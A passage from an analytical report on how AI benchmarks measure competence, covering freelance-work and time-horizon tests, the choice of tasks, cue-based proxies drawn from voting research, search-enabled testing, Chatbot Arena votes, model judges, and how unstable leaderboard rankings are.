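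Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. More reassuringly, the researchers rechecked every pass and, in a sample of 50 projects, found no work that evaluators had wrongly failed.

The scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results for three newer models as of July 2026:

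| Best or newly tested AI | Projects passed | Share of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (previous leader) | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

Part of the rise may come from better tools and more resources. The three new models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whereas the average product in the first round cost $2.34 to generate. Giving models proper tools is a fair way to find out what they can do, but it makes it hard to tell how much the models themselves have improved.

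The center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it to notice this. Measuring a model's competence by having it do the task therefore requires judges who know the task well, and they are expensive.

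### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports performance as a length of time. People with the right skills do most of its tasks first, and the time they need becomes the length of the task. METR then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures, roughly of this form:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the probability that the model succeeds, t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, a model would complete 88% of half-hour tasks and 12% of eight-hour tasks. The formula is the same as the one for a single ability, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

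A time horizon is easy to understand, and evaluators can keep adding longer tasks as models improve. But the measure makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This is broadly true of software tasks, which make up most of METR's set. It was also true of GDPval, where models did best on tasks under two hours and worse as tasks got longer.

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken a professional, models did no worse on the longer ones. Models can't yet transcribe music well, though a skilled musician can do it quickly, and they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Because success doesn't fall as projects get longer, the slope β is close to zero and there is no meaningful horizon. The models passed so few projects that the exact slope is uncertain, but a two-hour horizon in software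 is still poor evidence of how models would do on two-hour jobs in general.

### The choice of tasks

GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, and both papers appeared in October 2025. Both teams collected real work from professionals and compared the model's version with a professional's. The benchmarks differed in their tools and pass marks, and also in the kind of work they tested. Mazeika and colleagues, who created the Remote Labor Index, describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. They wanted complete projects, and many of theirs involve design, video or 3D models.

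Critics of benchmarks can therefore argue that testing on real tasks still depends on the designers' judgement, because they have to decide which jobs matter instead of which facts. GDPval ranked occupations by total wages, which excludes unpaid work such as raising children or looking after a sick parent. It considered only occupations in which at least 60% of the work was digital, and it used a language model to classify tasks as digital or not. These choices are reasonable for a study of AI's effect on the American economy, but a health ministry or a trade union would have drawn up a different list.

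The Remote Labor Index excludes content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them "would not provide much information". That makes sense for tracking progress, but it directly affects the score. The paper calls this score an "automation rate", but the 2.5% it reports is not an estimate of how much remote work AI could do, because the benchmark leaves out some of the work that models do best.

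The weighting of projects also affects the result. The automation rate counts a $20 project the same as a $10,000 one. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, mostly cheap ones that made up only 1.2% of the total value.

Both teams also had to leave out work that they couldn't give to a model as a set of files. GDPval has no tasks that depend on personal data, a company's own software, extensive unwritten knowledge or talking to other people. The Remote Labor Index has no tutoring or project management. GDPval also gives the model all the background it needs, which a manager seldom does. When OpenAI cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

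In a review for Epoch AI, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined these two tests and a similar one. They expect progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are so self-contained that even very high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs. Similarly, a tester can easily check whether McClelland's service station attendant knows how to change a tyre, and may conclude that he is good at his job without ever seeing him deal with a customer.

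Even designers who agreed on the job would have to choose particular tasks from it. Educational researchers ran into this problem when American schools began to replace multiple-choice tests with practical ones, such as science experiments. In 1993 Richard Shavelson, Gail Baxter and Xiaohong Gao studied how much scores on such tests depended on the tasks, the occasion, the raters and the method of testing. The choice of tasks was the largest source of error. A pupil who did well on one experiment could do badly on another in the same subject, so researchers needed many tasks to measure a pupil's ability in science reliably.

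If models are similarly uneven, GDPval's results for single occupations deserve caution. OpenAI has nine comparisons per task for each model, or 45 per occupation, but all 45 come from the same five tasks. More graders would give a better idea of how well a model did those five tasks, but not of how it would do on the rest of a lawyer's or a nurse's work.

The overall scores are based on more projects. If the 240 freelance projects were a random sample of similar work, Fable 5's true rate would plausibly be between about 11% and 21%, which is precise enough to show a large improvement since 2025. But the projects weren't a random sample, and this range doesn't account for the categories the designers removed.

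### Records of real work

Defenders of this approach can reply that a choice of tasks is easier to check than a choice of trivia questions, because governments and companies keep records of paid work. GLUE's designers had nothing similar for language. Anyone who doubts OpenAI's choice of occupations can check it against wage data. Mazeika and colleagues compared their projects with a random sample of Upwork jobs and found about the same average completion time. They also found that earlier benchmarks concentrated on software, web research and writing, which make up a much smaller share of freelance work than of those benchmarks.

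This is a good reply, but people designed the records too. O*NET describes the ongoing duties of long-term jobs, and some of its activities are as vague as "Retrieve information from electronic sources". A benchmark could cover that activity with a single web search. Mazeika and colleagues rejected O*NET for this reason and used Upwork's categories, which suit freelance projects but wouldn't suit hospital work.

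Outsiders also can't check most of the tasks, because only 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks and ten of the 240 freelance projects are public. Mazeika and colleagues keep the other 230 projects private so that developers can't train models on them. McClelland thought practice was harmless when the test was the job itself, but a model trained on these 240 projects might learn to do little else.

A larger sample of tasks would make any one designer's choices matter less. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers to test whether AI improves suddenly at a few kinds of work (a crashing wave) or gradually at most kinds (a rising tide). They found mostly rising tides. If so, two teams with different lists of tasks should see similar trends, even if scores are much higher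 on one list than the other. But the study included only text tasks that a language model could attempt, so the finding may not extend to the design and video work in the Remote Labor Index.

The records also show how common a kind of work is and what it pays, but not how well someone should do it. For its own work, Epoch AI judged models by the standard it expects of employees. It tested them on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round with six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's scoring guides.

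In November Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were at the top of its general capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard. A model can earn a good deal of partial credit and still produce work that an employer would send back.

Epoch, a research organisation, used eleven of its own tasks to test whether AI could do its work. Its staff are the right people to decide what that work is and when it is good enough. The same is true of a history teacher in Dhaka who tests models on her own syllabus. But another employer would have picked different tasks, so Epoch's results are weak evidence about work in general. The designers' choices become a problem when people with different work treat the score as a measure of general competence.

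## The view that proxies are enough

Testing people or models on real work is slow and expensive, and most people who have to choose a candidate or a model will never do it. Defenders of proxies say that they often don't need to, because a quicker, cheaper method leads to the same choice. The word "proxy" covers two things here. A voter who follows a trusted group's endorsement is using a *cue* in place of detailed knowledge. If cues work well, a test of detailed knowledge will underrate people who rely on them. An evaluator who ranks models by how many people prefer their answers is using popularity as a *stand-in* for competence, and may not need a designer's list of questions if the stand-in works well.

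### Voting like a well-informed person

In 1988 Californians voted on five rival ballot measures about car insurance. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters to find out whether those who knew little about the measures could still vote like well-informed voters. Those who knew few details but knew which measures the insurance industry supported voted almost exactly like well-informed voters, with a gap of less than three percentage points on every measure. Among voters who knew neither the details nor the industry's position, the gap was 8 to 49 points.

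Lupia's scale gave people credit for leaving wrong options blank, so some of his well-informed voters may have been guessing. On a scale that counts only the options people chose, the gap for voters who knew the industry's position grows to between 3 and 8 points. That is still much smaller than the gap of 11 to 36 points for voters who didn't know it.

But voting like a well-informed person is a sign of competence only if well-informed people vote well. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins questioned 1,002 people leaving polling stations in San Diego in 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have made utilities generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Voters who knew that the utilities opposed it voted like those who knew the basic facts about it, as Lupia would expect. Yet neither group was more likely than uninformed voters to vote in line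 with their stated preferences on energy policy. The researchers accept that their measure is rough, since someone could favour renewable energy and still think the proposition was bad policy.

### When an adviser deserves trust

Lupia claimed only that some cues are enough. He and Mathew McCubbins worked out when a person should believe an adviser, and *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) gives the proofs. In their model, an adviser who may lie tells a listener which of two options is better. The listener has to consider the probability *k* that the adviser knows the answer and the probability *c* that they both want the same outcome.

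For a coin toss, the reasoning is short. An adviser who knows how the coin landed will tell the truth if he gains from a correct guess and lie if he gains from a wrong one. An adviser who doesn't know will be right half the time. The probability that the advice is correct is therefore

kc + (1 − k)/2 = 1/2 + k(c − 1/2)

If *k* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.9, the advice is right 82% of the time. If *c* falls to 0.5, or if *k* is zero, the advice is no better than a coin toss. In Lupia's proof for the general case, too, the listener can sensibly believe the adviser only if *c* is above 0.5 and *k* is above zero.

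Penalties for lying, or a good chance that someone will check the advice, can take the place of shared interests. Lupia and McCubbins tested this by paying people to predict coin tosses they couldn't see, after hearing from an adviser who was free to lie. Boudreau and Lupia report that people trusted advisers who seemed knowledgeable and on their side. When those impressions were likely to be correct, people predicted far better than chance, and often as well as if they had seen the coin. They also did very well when the adviser wanted them to fail but faced a large enough penalty or risk of being checked.

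In this theory, the listener's impressions determine whom she believes, but she chooses well only if those impressions are accurate. Lupia and McCubbins (2000), in *The Institutional Foundations of Political Competence*, argue that political institutions give citizens better grounds for deciding whom to trust. For example, if a law makes campaigns reveal their donors, a voter can learn something about an endorser's interests.

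### Closing the gap in mathematics

Everyone is equally ignorant about an unseen coin, so the coin experiments couldn't show whether advice helps people who know less to catch up. Boudreau (2007), in *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?*, replaced the coins with mathematics problems that had two possible answers. She paid 369 students for correct answers and deducted money for wrong ones. Some worked alone, and others first heard from an adviser who knew the answer. She then compared students with high scores on the SAT mathematics test, which American universities use in admissions, with students with much lower scores.

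| Adviser | Low scorers' earnings per problem | High scorers' earnings per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.07 | $0.25 |
| Paid when students are right | $0.36 | $0.42 |
| Fined $15 for a lie | $0.36 | $0.43 |
| Certain to be checked | $0.43 | $0.42 |
| Fined $5 for a lie | $0.06 | $0.19 |
| 50% chance of a check | $0.26 | $0.25 |
| 30% chance of a check | $0.02 | $0.15 |

In the conditions with fines, the adviser profited from students' mistakes. With 11 students in a session, he could make $5.50 if they all got a problem wrong. A lie would cost him $15, so he would lose at least $9.50 by lying. Telling the truth could cost him at most $5.50. The students knew all this, so they had good reason to believe him.

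With those strong incentives, the low scorers nearly caught up with the high scorers. A test of mathematical knowledge would have correctly ranked the two groups when they worked alone, but would have poorly predicted how they did with a trustworthy adviser. Under weaker incentives, high scorers did no better than they had alone. Low scorers improved with a $1 fine but not with a $5 one, an odd result that may be due to chance, since some conditions had only about 30 students.

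Voters seldom know an adviser's incentives as exactly as these students did. In the mock elections that Lau and Redlawsk used to study correct voting, participants had to work out what a party label or an endorsement implied. Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, found that heavy reliance on cues raised the probability of a correct vote by 20% among politically sophisticated participants and lowered it by almost 21% among unsophisticated ones.

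Using the party label made even sophisticated participants less likely to vote correctly when a candidate held an unusual mix of liberal and conservative views. It raised their chance of a correct vote from about 55% to 81% if the candidate was typical of his party, but lowered it from 77% to 58% if he was atypical. The participants decided how much to rely on cues, so those who relied on them heavily may have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure. But the result fits Boudreau's quite well. People can use cues in place of knowledge of the subject, but they still need some knowledge to tell which cues to follow.

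Lupia said in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?* that shortcuts have limits. Legislators need detailed knowledge that voters can do without, and voters need enough competing endorsers to choose from. Boudreau's experiments cast some doubt on competition as a safeguard, because two competing experts didn't reliably tell the truth unless there was also something like a penalty or a check.

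### Looking the answer up

A language model with a search engine can also look up answers it doesn't know. SimpleQA and similar tests are closed-book, meaning the model must answer from memory. If people normally use the model with search, a closed-book score may badly understate how often they get a correct answer.

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) wrote questions about 225 facts that had changed after the models they tested were trained, such as which club a footballer plays for. Excluding questions it declined to answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23.3% of the direct questions correctly from memory and 93.5% with its own search tool. The comparison is extreme because no model could have learned the new facts in training. When the researchers gave seven model configurations the same search results, the larger of two open OpenAI models did no better than the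 smaller, scoring 92.4% against 95.4%.

Search also helps with facts that a model could have learned. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports scores with and without tools on BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find on the web. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 from memory and gained 49.4 points from search. MiniMax M2.5 had the best score from memory but gained only 28.5. So a test meant to measure search partly measures memory, because some models can answer many of the questions from memory.

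Google's researchers test the two abilities separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* has one set of questions for models to answer from memory and another for them to answer with a search tool. A few of its 15 models show how different the results can be:

| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
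| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came second when answering from memory and 13th with search. Scores ranged from 15.8% to 76.4% without search and from 60.0% to 83.8% with it, so the weakest models were much closer to the best when they could look things up. But the two sets of scores come from different questions, and the designers chose the memory questions partly because other models got them wrong, so the table doesn't show how much search adds. It does show that a designer's choice to forbid search greatly affects which models look competent.

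Models can also follow bad cues. In August 2026 Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had replaced him five months earlier. Across the seven configurations with the same search results, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model had read only the snippets on the results page, compared with 1.3% when it had opened and cited a page. The weakest model, qwen3-8b, opened no page in 76% of its searches and most often cited pages that contradicted its answers.

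This looks like Lau and Redlawsk's finding about unsophisticated voters, but the cause may be simpler. The small OpenAI model that scored 95.4% nearly always opened a page. A closed-book test is still useful for anyone who will run a model offline or wants to know whether it can recognise a wrong search result. For most other purposes, an evaluator should give the model the tools it will have when people use it, and check whether it reads what it finds.

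### Letting users vote

Evaluators can also avoid writing questions by asking users which model they prefer. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. No designer chooses the questions or writes an answer key. The site turns the votes into ratings with a formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. This is the formula for a single ability again, with the rival's rating in place of the question's difficulty. Suppose voters compare A and B 1,000 times and choose A 640 times. The ratings that best fit this result differ by 400 × log₁₀(640/360), or about 100 points. With many models, the site fits all the ratings together, so it can compare two models that have rarely been paired.

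The formula gives each model one rating, as if all voters had the same taste. Zahra and colleagues, who audited SimpleQA, also compared the languages used in 600 conversations from a public collection of Arena chats with estimates for internet users.

| Language | Share of 600 conversations | Estimated share of internet users |
|---|---|---|
| English | 76.3% | 25.9% |
| Chinese | 1.8% | 19.4% |
| Spanish | 1.7% | 7.9% |
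| Arabic | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Hindi | 0.2% | 4.8% |

Arabic and Hindi appeared once each. The collection dates from 2023 and includes many conversations that may never have led to a vote, so today's voters could be different. People who speak several languages may also choose to write to a model in English. But these reservations don't easily explain such a large gap. The researchers say that Arena reflects the preferences of "English-speaking early adopters". Their data support "English-speaking" but provide little evidence about whether the users are early adopters.

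Their cultural rubric adds little here because nearly all the points again came from the row about English, which penalised even the 142 prompts in other languages.

A skewed pool of voters changes the ranking only if different groups of voters have different preferences. Suppose people who write in English prefer model A 60% of the time, while everyone else prefers model B 70% of the time. With the audit's share of English, A wins 53% of the votes and leads by 20 rating points. If the voters matched the estimates for internet users, with each group's preferences unchanged, B would win 62% and lead by 87 points.

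Style affects votes too. In 2024 Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang of the Arena team added the length and formatting of answers to the formula, to estimate how models would rank if their answers looked alike. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. An answer may be longer for good reasons, so this doesn't prove that voters were fooled, and the adjustment will remove some real quality along with the padding. Someone still has to decide how much of a model's style counts as merit, which is the kind of decision that voting seemed to avoid.

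Developers can also choose what voters see. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best result gains from luck as well as quality. If ten versions are equally good and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points, the highest of the ten will on average be about 15 points too high. That could easily reorder closely matched models, at least until more votes come in. A developer can also use the tests to find the version that voters like best, which may not be the one customers get. Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena with a version that Meta had tuned for conversation and didn't release.

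### Models as judges

Votes take time to collect, so many evaluators have a language model judge the answers instead. By Wang's count, about 40% of recent benchmark papers do this. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that judge models favoured longer answers and sometimes changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A judge model that matches people's votes may also share their bias towards longer answers.

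Evaluators can narrow the judge's task by telling it what to look for. For the image questions in the FACTS benchmark, people wrote a list of facts for each question and marked some as essential. A judge model then checked each answer, which passed only if it included the essential facts and did not contradict any facts.

Google's researchers compared these verdicts with people's. The judge's macro F1 score, where 100 means perfect agreement, was 72.3 for including the facts and 78.2 for avoiding contradictions. It caught 78% of the contradictions that people had found, but when it reported one, people agreed only 63% of the time. The top three models on this part of the benchmark were within three points of each other, so these errors could change their order if the judge was harsher on one model's style than another's.

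Even a perfect judge would still have needed the designers' rule for combining the two verdicts. GPT-5's answers avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's (64.7% against 58.8%) but included the essential facts less often (59.9% against 67.7%). Someone mainly concerned about false statements could reasonably prefer GPT-5, even though Gemini scored higher overall.

### Whose judgement a proxy brings in

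Lupia and McCubbins's conditions for trusting an adviser can help evaluators decide when to rely on Arena's voters or a judge model. Lupia and McCubbins did not propose applying them to AI evaluation; this report makes that comparison.

Arena's voters know which answer they enjoyed reading. This makes them good judges for a company that wants a chatbot for casual conversation in English, and they probably want much the same as its customers. They are less reliable on a legal question or a long calculation, where a voter who needed to ask may not be able to tell which answer is correct. They face no penalty for a careless vote, and on most questions nobody checks it. Their interests may also differ from those of the ranking's readers, since a school has to deal with a chatbot's mistakes and a voter who picks a charming answer does not.

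A judge model's knowledge depends on the task and on what evaluators give it. It may need to know little about the subject if it has a good list of facts, but it can miss serious faults if it lacks the right software. This happened to the Center for AI Safety's AI judge, which passed nearly three times as much freelance work as human judges did. Unlike Boudreau's advisers, a model doesn't profit from a wrong verdict, but its training may have given it preferences that the evaluator doesn't share, such as a preference for longer answers.

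Checking also works differently for a judge model. Boudreau's advisers told the truth because they expected to lose money if they lied. Planning to check a tenth of a trained judge model's verdicts won't make it more accurate. The check can only show how often the model is wrong, and evaluators then have to correct the errors or stop using the model. Walters and colleagues were stricter. Their judge model could approve a citation only by quoting the supporting text from the page, and a person made every unfavourable decision that required judgement.

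So a proxy can remove some of the designers' assumptions, but it still depends on someone's or some system's judgement. Allowing search removes the assumption that a competent model must remember the facts, but makes the result depend on which pages the search engine returns. Arena replaces the designers' questions and answer key with users' own questions and judgements, so its ranking depends on which users take part and which versions of their models developers enter. A judge model given a list of required facts mostly applies the designers' standard, while one told only to choose the better answer applies whatever standard it learned in training.

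This exchange can be a good one. The teacher in Dhaka might reasonably rely on a ranking by other history teachers in Bangladesh who had tried the models on the same syllabus. They know the subject and want the same thing for their pupils, and she could check a few of their verdicts herself. She has much less reason to trust a ranking based on the votes of strangers writing mostly in English, even millions of them.

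## Whether different items would put a different model first

Suppose a benchmark covers history and mathematics. Model A answers 90% of the history questions correctly and 60% of the mathematics questions, while model B scores 75% and 85%. If history makes up 70% of the test, A leads 81% to 78%. If each subject makes up half, B leads 80% to 75%.

A is 15 points better at history and B is 25 points better at mathematics. If w is the share of history questions, A comes first when

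15w > 25(1 − w)

which means when w is above 62.5%. Two teams could therefore agree on every question and every answer and still put different models first, because one team cared more about history.

Under the one-factor formula, only luck could reverse the order like this, so people who believe in a general ability expect rankings to stay the same when the items change. People who think tests reflect their designers' worldview expect different items to change the rankings, as they changed the order of Black and white respondents in the survey about state violence.

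Rankings can also change for reasons that have little to do with anyone's values. A may lead because this sample of questions happened to suit it, or the models may be so close that a trivial decision, such as the order of the answer choices, determines which comes first. The designers' idea of competence affects the result only if the models have different strengths, as A and B do, and designers disagree about which strengths should count.

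### Choosing half the tasks

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) used the SuperGLUE results of about 55 earlier-generation language models to rank them on different combinations of the benchmark's eight tasks. Across the 70 possible combinations of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

Only six of the 55 models came first on any subset, whereas about 40 would have done so at least once if chance had picked each winner. The subsets share tasks, which also keeps the number down. So largely the same models were strong across the tasks, but their exact order varied. Small gaps between the models are to be expected, because many were variants of the same basic design.

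Image models showed different strengths more clearly. Dehghani and colleagues compared 32 of them on 19 tasks in three groups: ordinary photographs, specialist pictures such as satellite images and medical scans, and tasks about the structure of a scene, such as judging how far away an object is. A different model came first in each group. They concluded that a method has to win a "benchmark lottery" before other researchers see it as superior. The result is evidence that the choice of tasks can change which model comes first, but weaker evidence that it still does, because models have changed a great deal since 2021.

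### Luck at the top

When two models answer the same N questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is roughly

√(d / N)

where d is the share of questions that only one of them gets right. If A and B differ on 20% of 500 questions, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so A's lead of 3 points could easily be luck. With 5,000 questions, it would be about 0.6 points and the lead would be fairly secure.

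Luck matters more when many models compete. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the object was worth, and economists call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, argue that leaderboards have the same problem, because the model in first place is likely to be one that was both good and lucky. They redrew each benchmark's tasks at random thousands of times and ranked the entries again after each draw. From this they estimated how much luck had added to the top score and which entries were too close to separate. They did this for 14 benchmarks, including these five:

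| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Points that luck added to the top score | Entries in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.9 | 13 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.9 | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 0.1 | 2 |

In a snapshot based on the February 2026 leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, two entries tied for first place with 79.2%. Each came first in only about 30% of the redrawn tests, and the third entry came first in 26%. Both leaders used the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus, in different software, so this leaderboard could hardly show which model was best. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9 points that Xu and colleagues attribute to luck.

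Each redrawn test had only about 268 tasks instead of 500, which probably makes the order look a little less settled than it was. But the researchers also found a good deal of luck with a simpler check. They ranked the entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and then scored the leader on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the leader's score on the first half was off by about 2.4 points on average.

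A model with a clearer lead is more likely to stay first when the questions change. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) describes an 899-question knowledge test on which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first. When the researchers kept a random half of the questions from each discipline, the model stayed first in 94% of 1,000 draws. They warn that the test can't separate models less than about 2 points apart.

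Both studies drew new tests from the designers' own questions, so the new tests kept the designers' idea of the subject. The results show how much a ranking could change if the same team wrote its test again. A test written by a team with different priorities could change the ranking more.

Rankings based on users' votes can be fragile too. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that changing fewer than 1% of the votes could replace the top model on Chatbot Arena and similar leaderboards. The researchers chose which votes to change for the greatest effect, so chance variation would seldom have as large an effect. But these changes could replace the top model only because the leads were small.

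### The same questions in a different format

Model rankings can change even when the subject matter of the questions stays the same. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested 11 models on MMLU's questions after reordering the answers, replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols, or changing how they read off a model's choice. Some models moved by as many as eight places in the ranking.

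In one experiment, researchers shuffled the answer choices in three MMLU subjects: college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts. Yi-6b fell from third to ninth, while Yi-34b and Llama2-70b stayed first and second. Luck probably contributed to the changes, because most of the models between third and ninth place were within a few points of each other and the three subjects are a small part of MMLU. The researchers suspected that some models had been fitted too closely to the benchmark's style, but they couldn't check because the training data was secret.

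Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, ran a larger version with newer models. He gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 reasonable set-ups. Four models came first at least once, but two of them took first place in 24 of the set-ups between them, with median leads of 4.9 and 2.7 percentage points. The other two came first once each, one by a single question and the other by three.

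*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that model rankings mostly held on MMLU when researchers changed the words or grammar of the questions but kept the meaning. Rankings held less well on SQuAD, a reading test, and on AMEGA, a medical one.

These experiments give good reason to distrust a narrow lead. But none of them changes which knowledge or skill a question is about, so they provide little evidence that designers with different priorities would put a different model first.

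### American questions in MMLU

The complaint that MMLU favours American knowledge is about which knowledge the benchmark prioritises. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to review 2,850 of its questions, 50 from each subject. At least three people judged whether each question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. For 792 questions, or 28% of the sample, a majority said it did. The share in the full benchmark could differ, because some subjects have many more questions than others and the sample weighted them all equally.

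The paper also reports that 84.9% of the questions needing geographic knowledge were about North America (64.5%) or Europe (20.4%). These are percentages of the questions that reviewers linked to a single region, not of MMLU or of all 792 culturally sensitive questions. Among questions linked to a single culture, 86.5% were about Western culture and 4% about South Asian culture.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on translations into many languages. They compared each model's rank on the whole sample with its rank on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. On average across languages, 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions, moving 7.3 places in total, compared with 3.4 models and 3.7 places on the other questions. Even on the sensitive questions, a model moved only about half a place on average, although one shift in Malagasy reached five places.

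Part of the difference between the two sets was almost inevitable, because the 2,058 other questions make up 72% of the sample that Singh and colleagues used for comparison. A ranking based on those questions was bound to be closer to the ranking on the whole sample. The sensitive set is also smaller, so chance affects its ranking more. The two sets also cover different subjects: humanities questions are 55.8% of the sensitive set and 10.1% of the rest, while science, technology and mathematics questions are 2.9% and 45.0%. A model may therefore have ranked higher on the sensitive questions because it was better at philosophy than at physics.

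The sensitive questions are also mostly American, so a model that does well on them hasn't shown that it knows other cultures. The history teacher in Dhaka would learn little from this ranking because MMLU has few questions about South Asia. Singh and colleagues showed convincingly that MMLU leans towards the United States, but they had much less evidence on whether a test that leaned towards Bangladesh would rank the models differently.

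### Changing the mix of subjects

A more direct test is to sort a large pool of questions by subject and vary the mix. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) does this with questions from 54 benchmarks. A language model labelled the questions by subject with about 87% accuracy. The researchers tested 15 models whose weights anyone can download on about 33,000 English questions.

They found that 31 of the 105 pairs of models (29.5%) changed order between science and "Art & Sports". A typical model's best and worst ranks across the six subject areas were five places apart. Among pairs with similar overall scores, the median overall gap was 1.2 points, but the median pair differed by an average of 4.7 points within subjects. Their overall scores were close because one model's advantage in some subjects offset the other's advantage elsewhere, as with models A and B.

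This is the best evidence here that what designers value can determine which of two models with similar scores ranks first. With so many questions, luck could explain some of the reversals, but probably not most of them.

Few designers would replace science with sport entirely, so the researchers also tried more realistic mixes. They built 1,000-question tests in four ways: drawing questions at random, balancing the subjects, copying the subject mix of Chatbot Arena, and copying that of MixEval, another general benchmark. The average model's English score varied by 3.4 points depending on the method. Slightly more than half of the comparisons showed a statistically significant shift in a model's rank, but with 100 tests built each way, even a small shift can be significant.

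The researchers then chose questions to suit particular uses. For a legal chatbot, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came first and its Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B second, the reverse of their order on the balanced test. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the top two stayed the same and a different model came third. A law firm that relied on the balanced test would still have got the second-best model for its purpose.

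Designers can also change the mix without meaning to. When they average the scores, a subject affects the ranking more if models' scores on it are further apart. Suppose the two subjects in the opening example count equally, but half the mathematics questions have random answer keys. B's lead in mathematics would shrink from 25 points to 12.5, and A, with its 15-point lead in history, would come first. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) tried changes like this on real benchmarks. The more differently a benchmark's tasks ranked the models, the more easily such changes altered the overall result.

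Ranking models by how often they beat each other, as HELM did, avoids this problem, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, two models each win 10 of their 18 contests over nine tasks. When another model is added, the first model beats it on six tasks and the second beats it on all nine. The second now leads by 19 wins to 16, although the questions and the two models are the same as before. (The paper gives 17 instead of 16, apparently by mistake.)

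### Unequal practice

Some disagreement between benchmarks comes from how familiar each model is with the type of task, as *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* found. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured the effect across 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They ranked the models as released, then, for each benchmark, gave every model the same training on that benchmark's practice questions and ranked them again.

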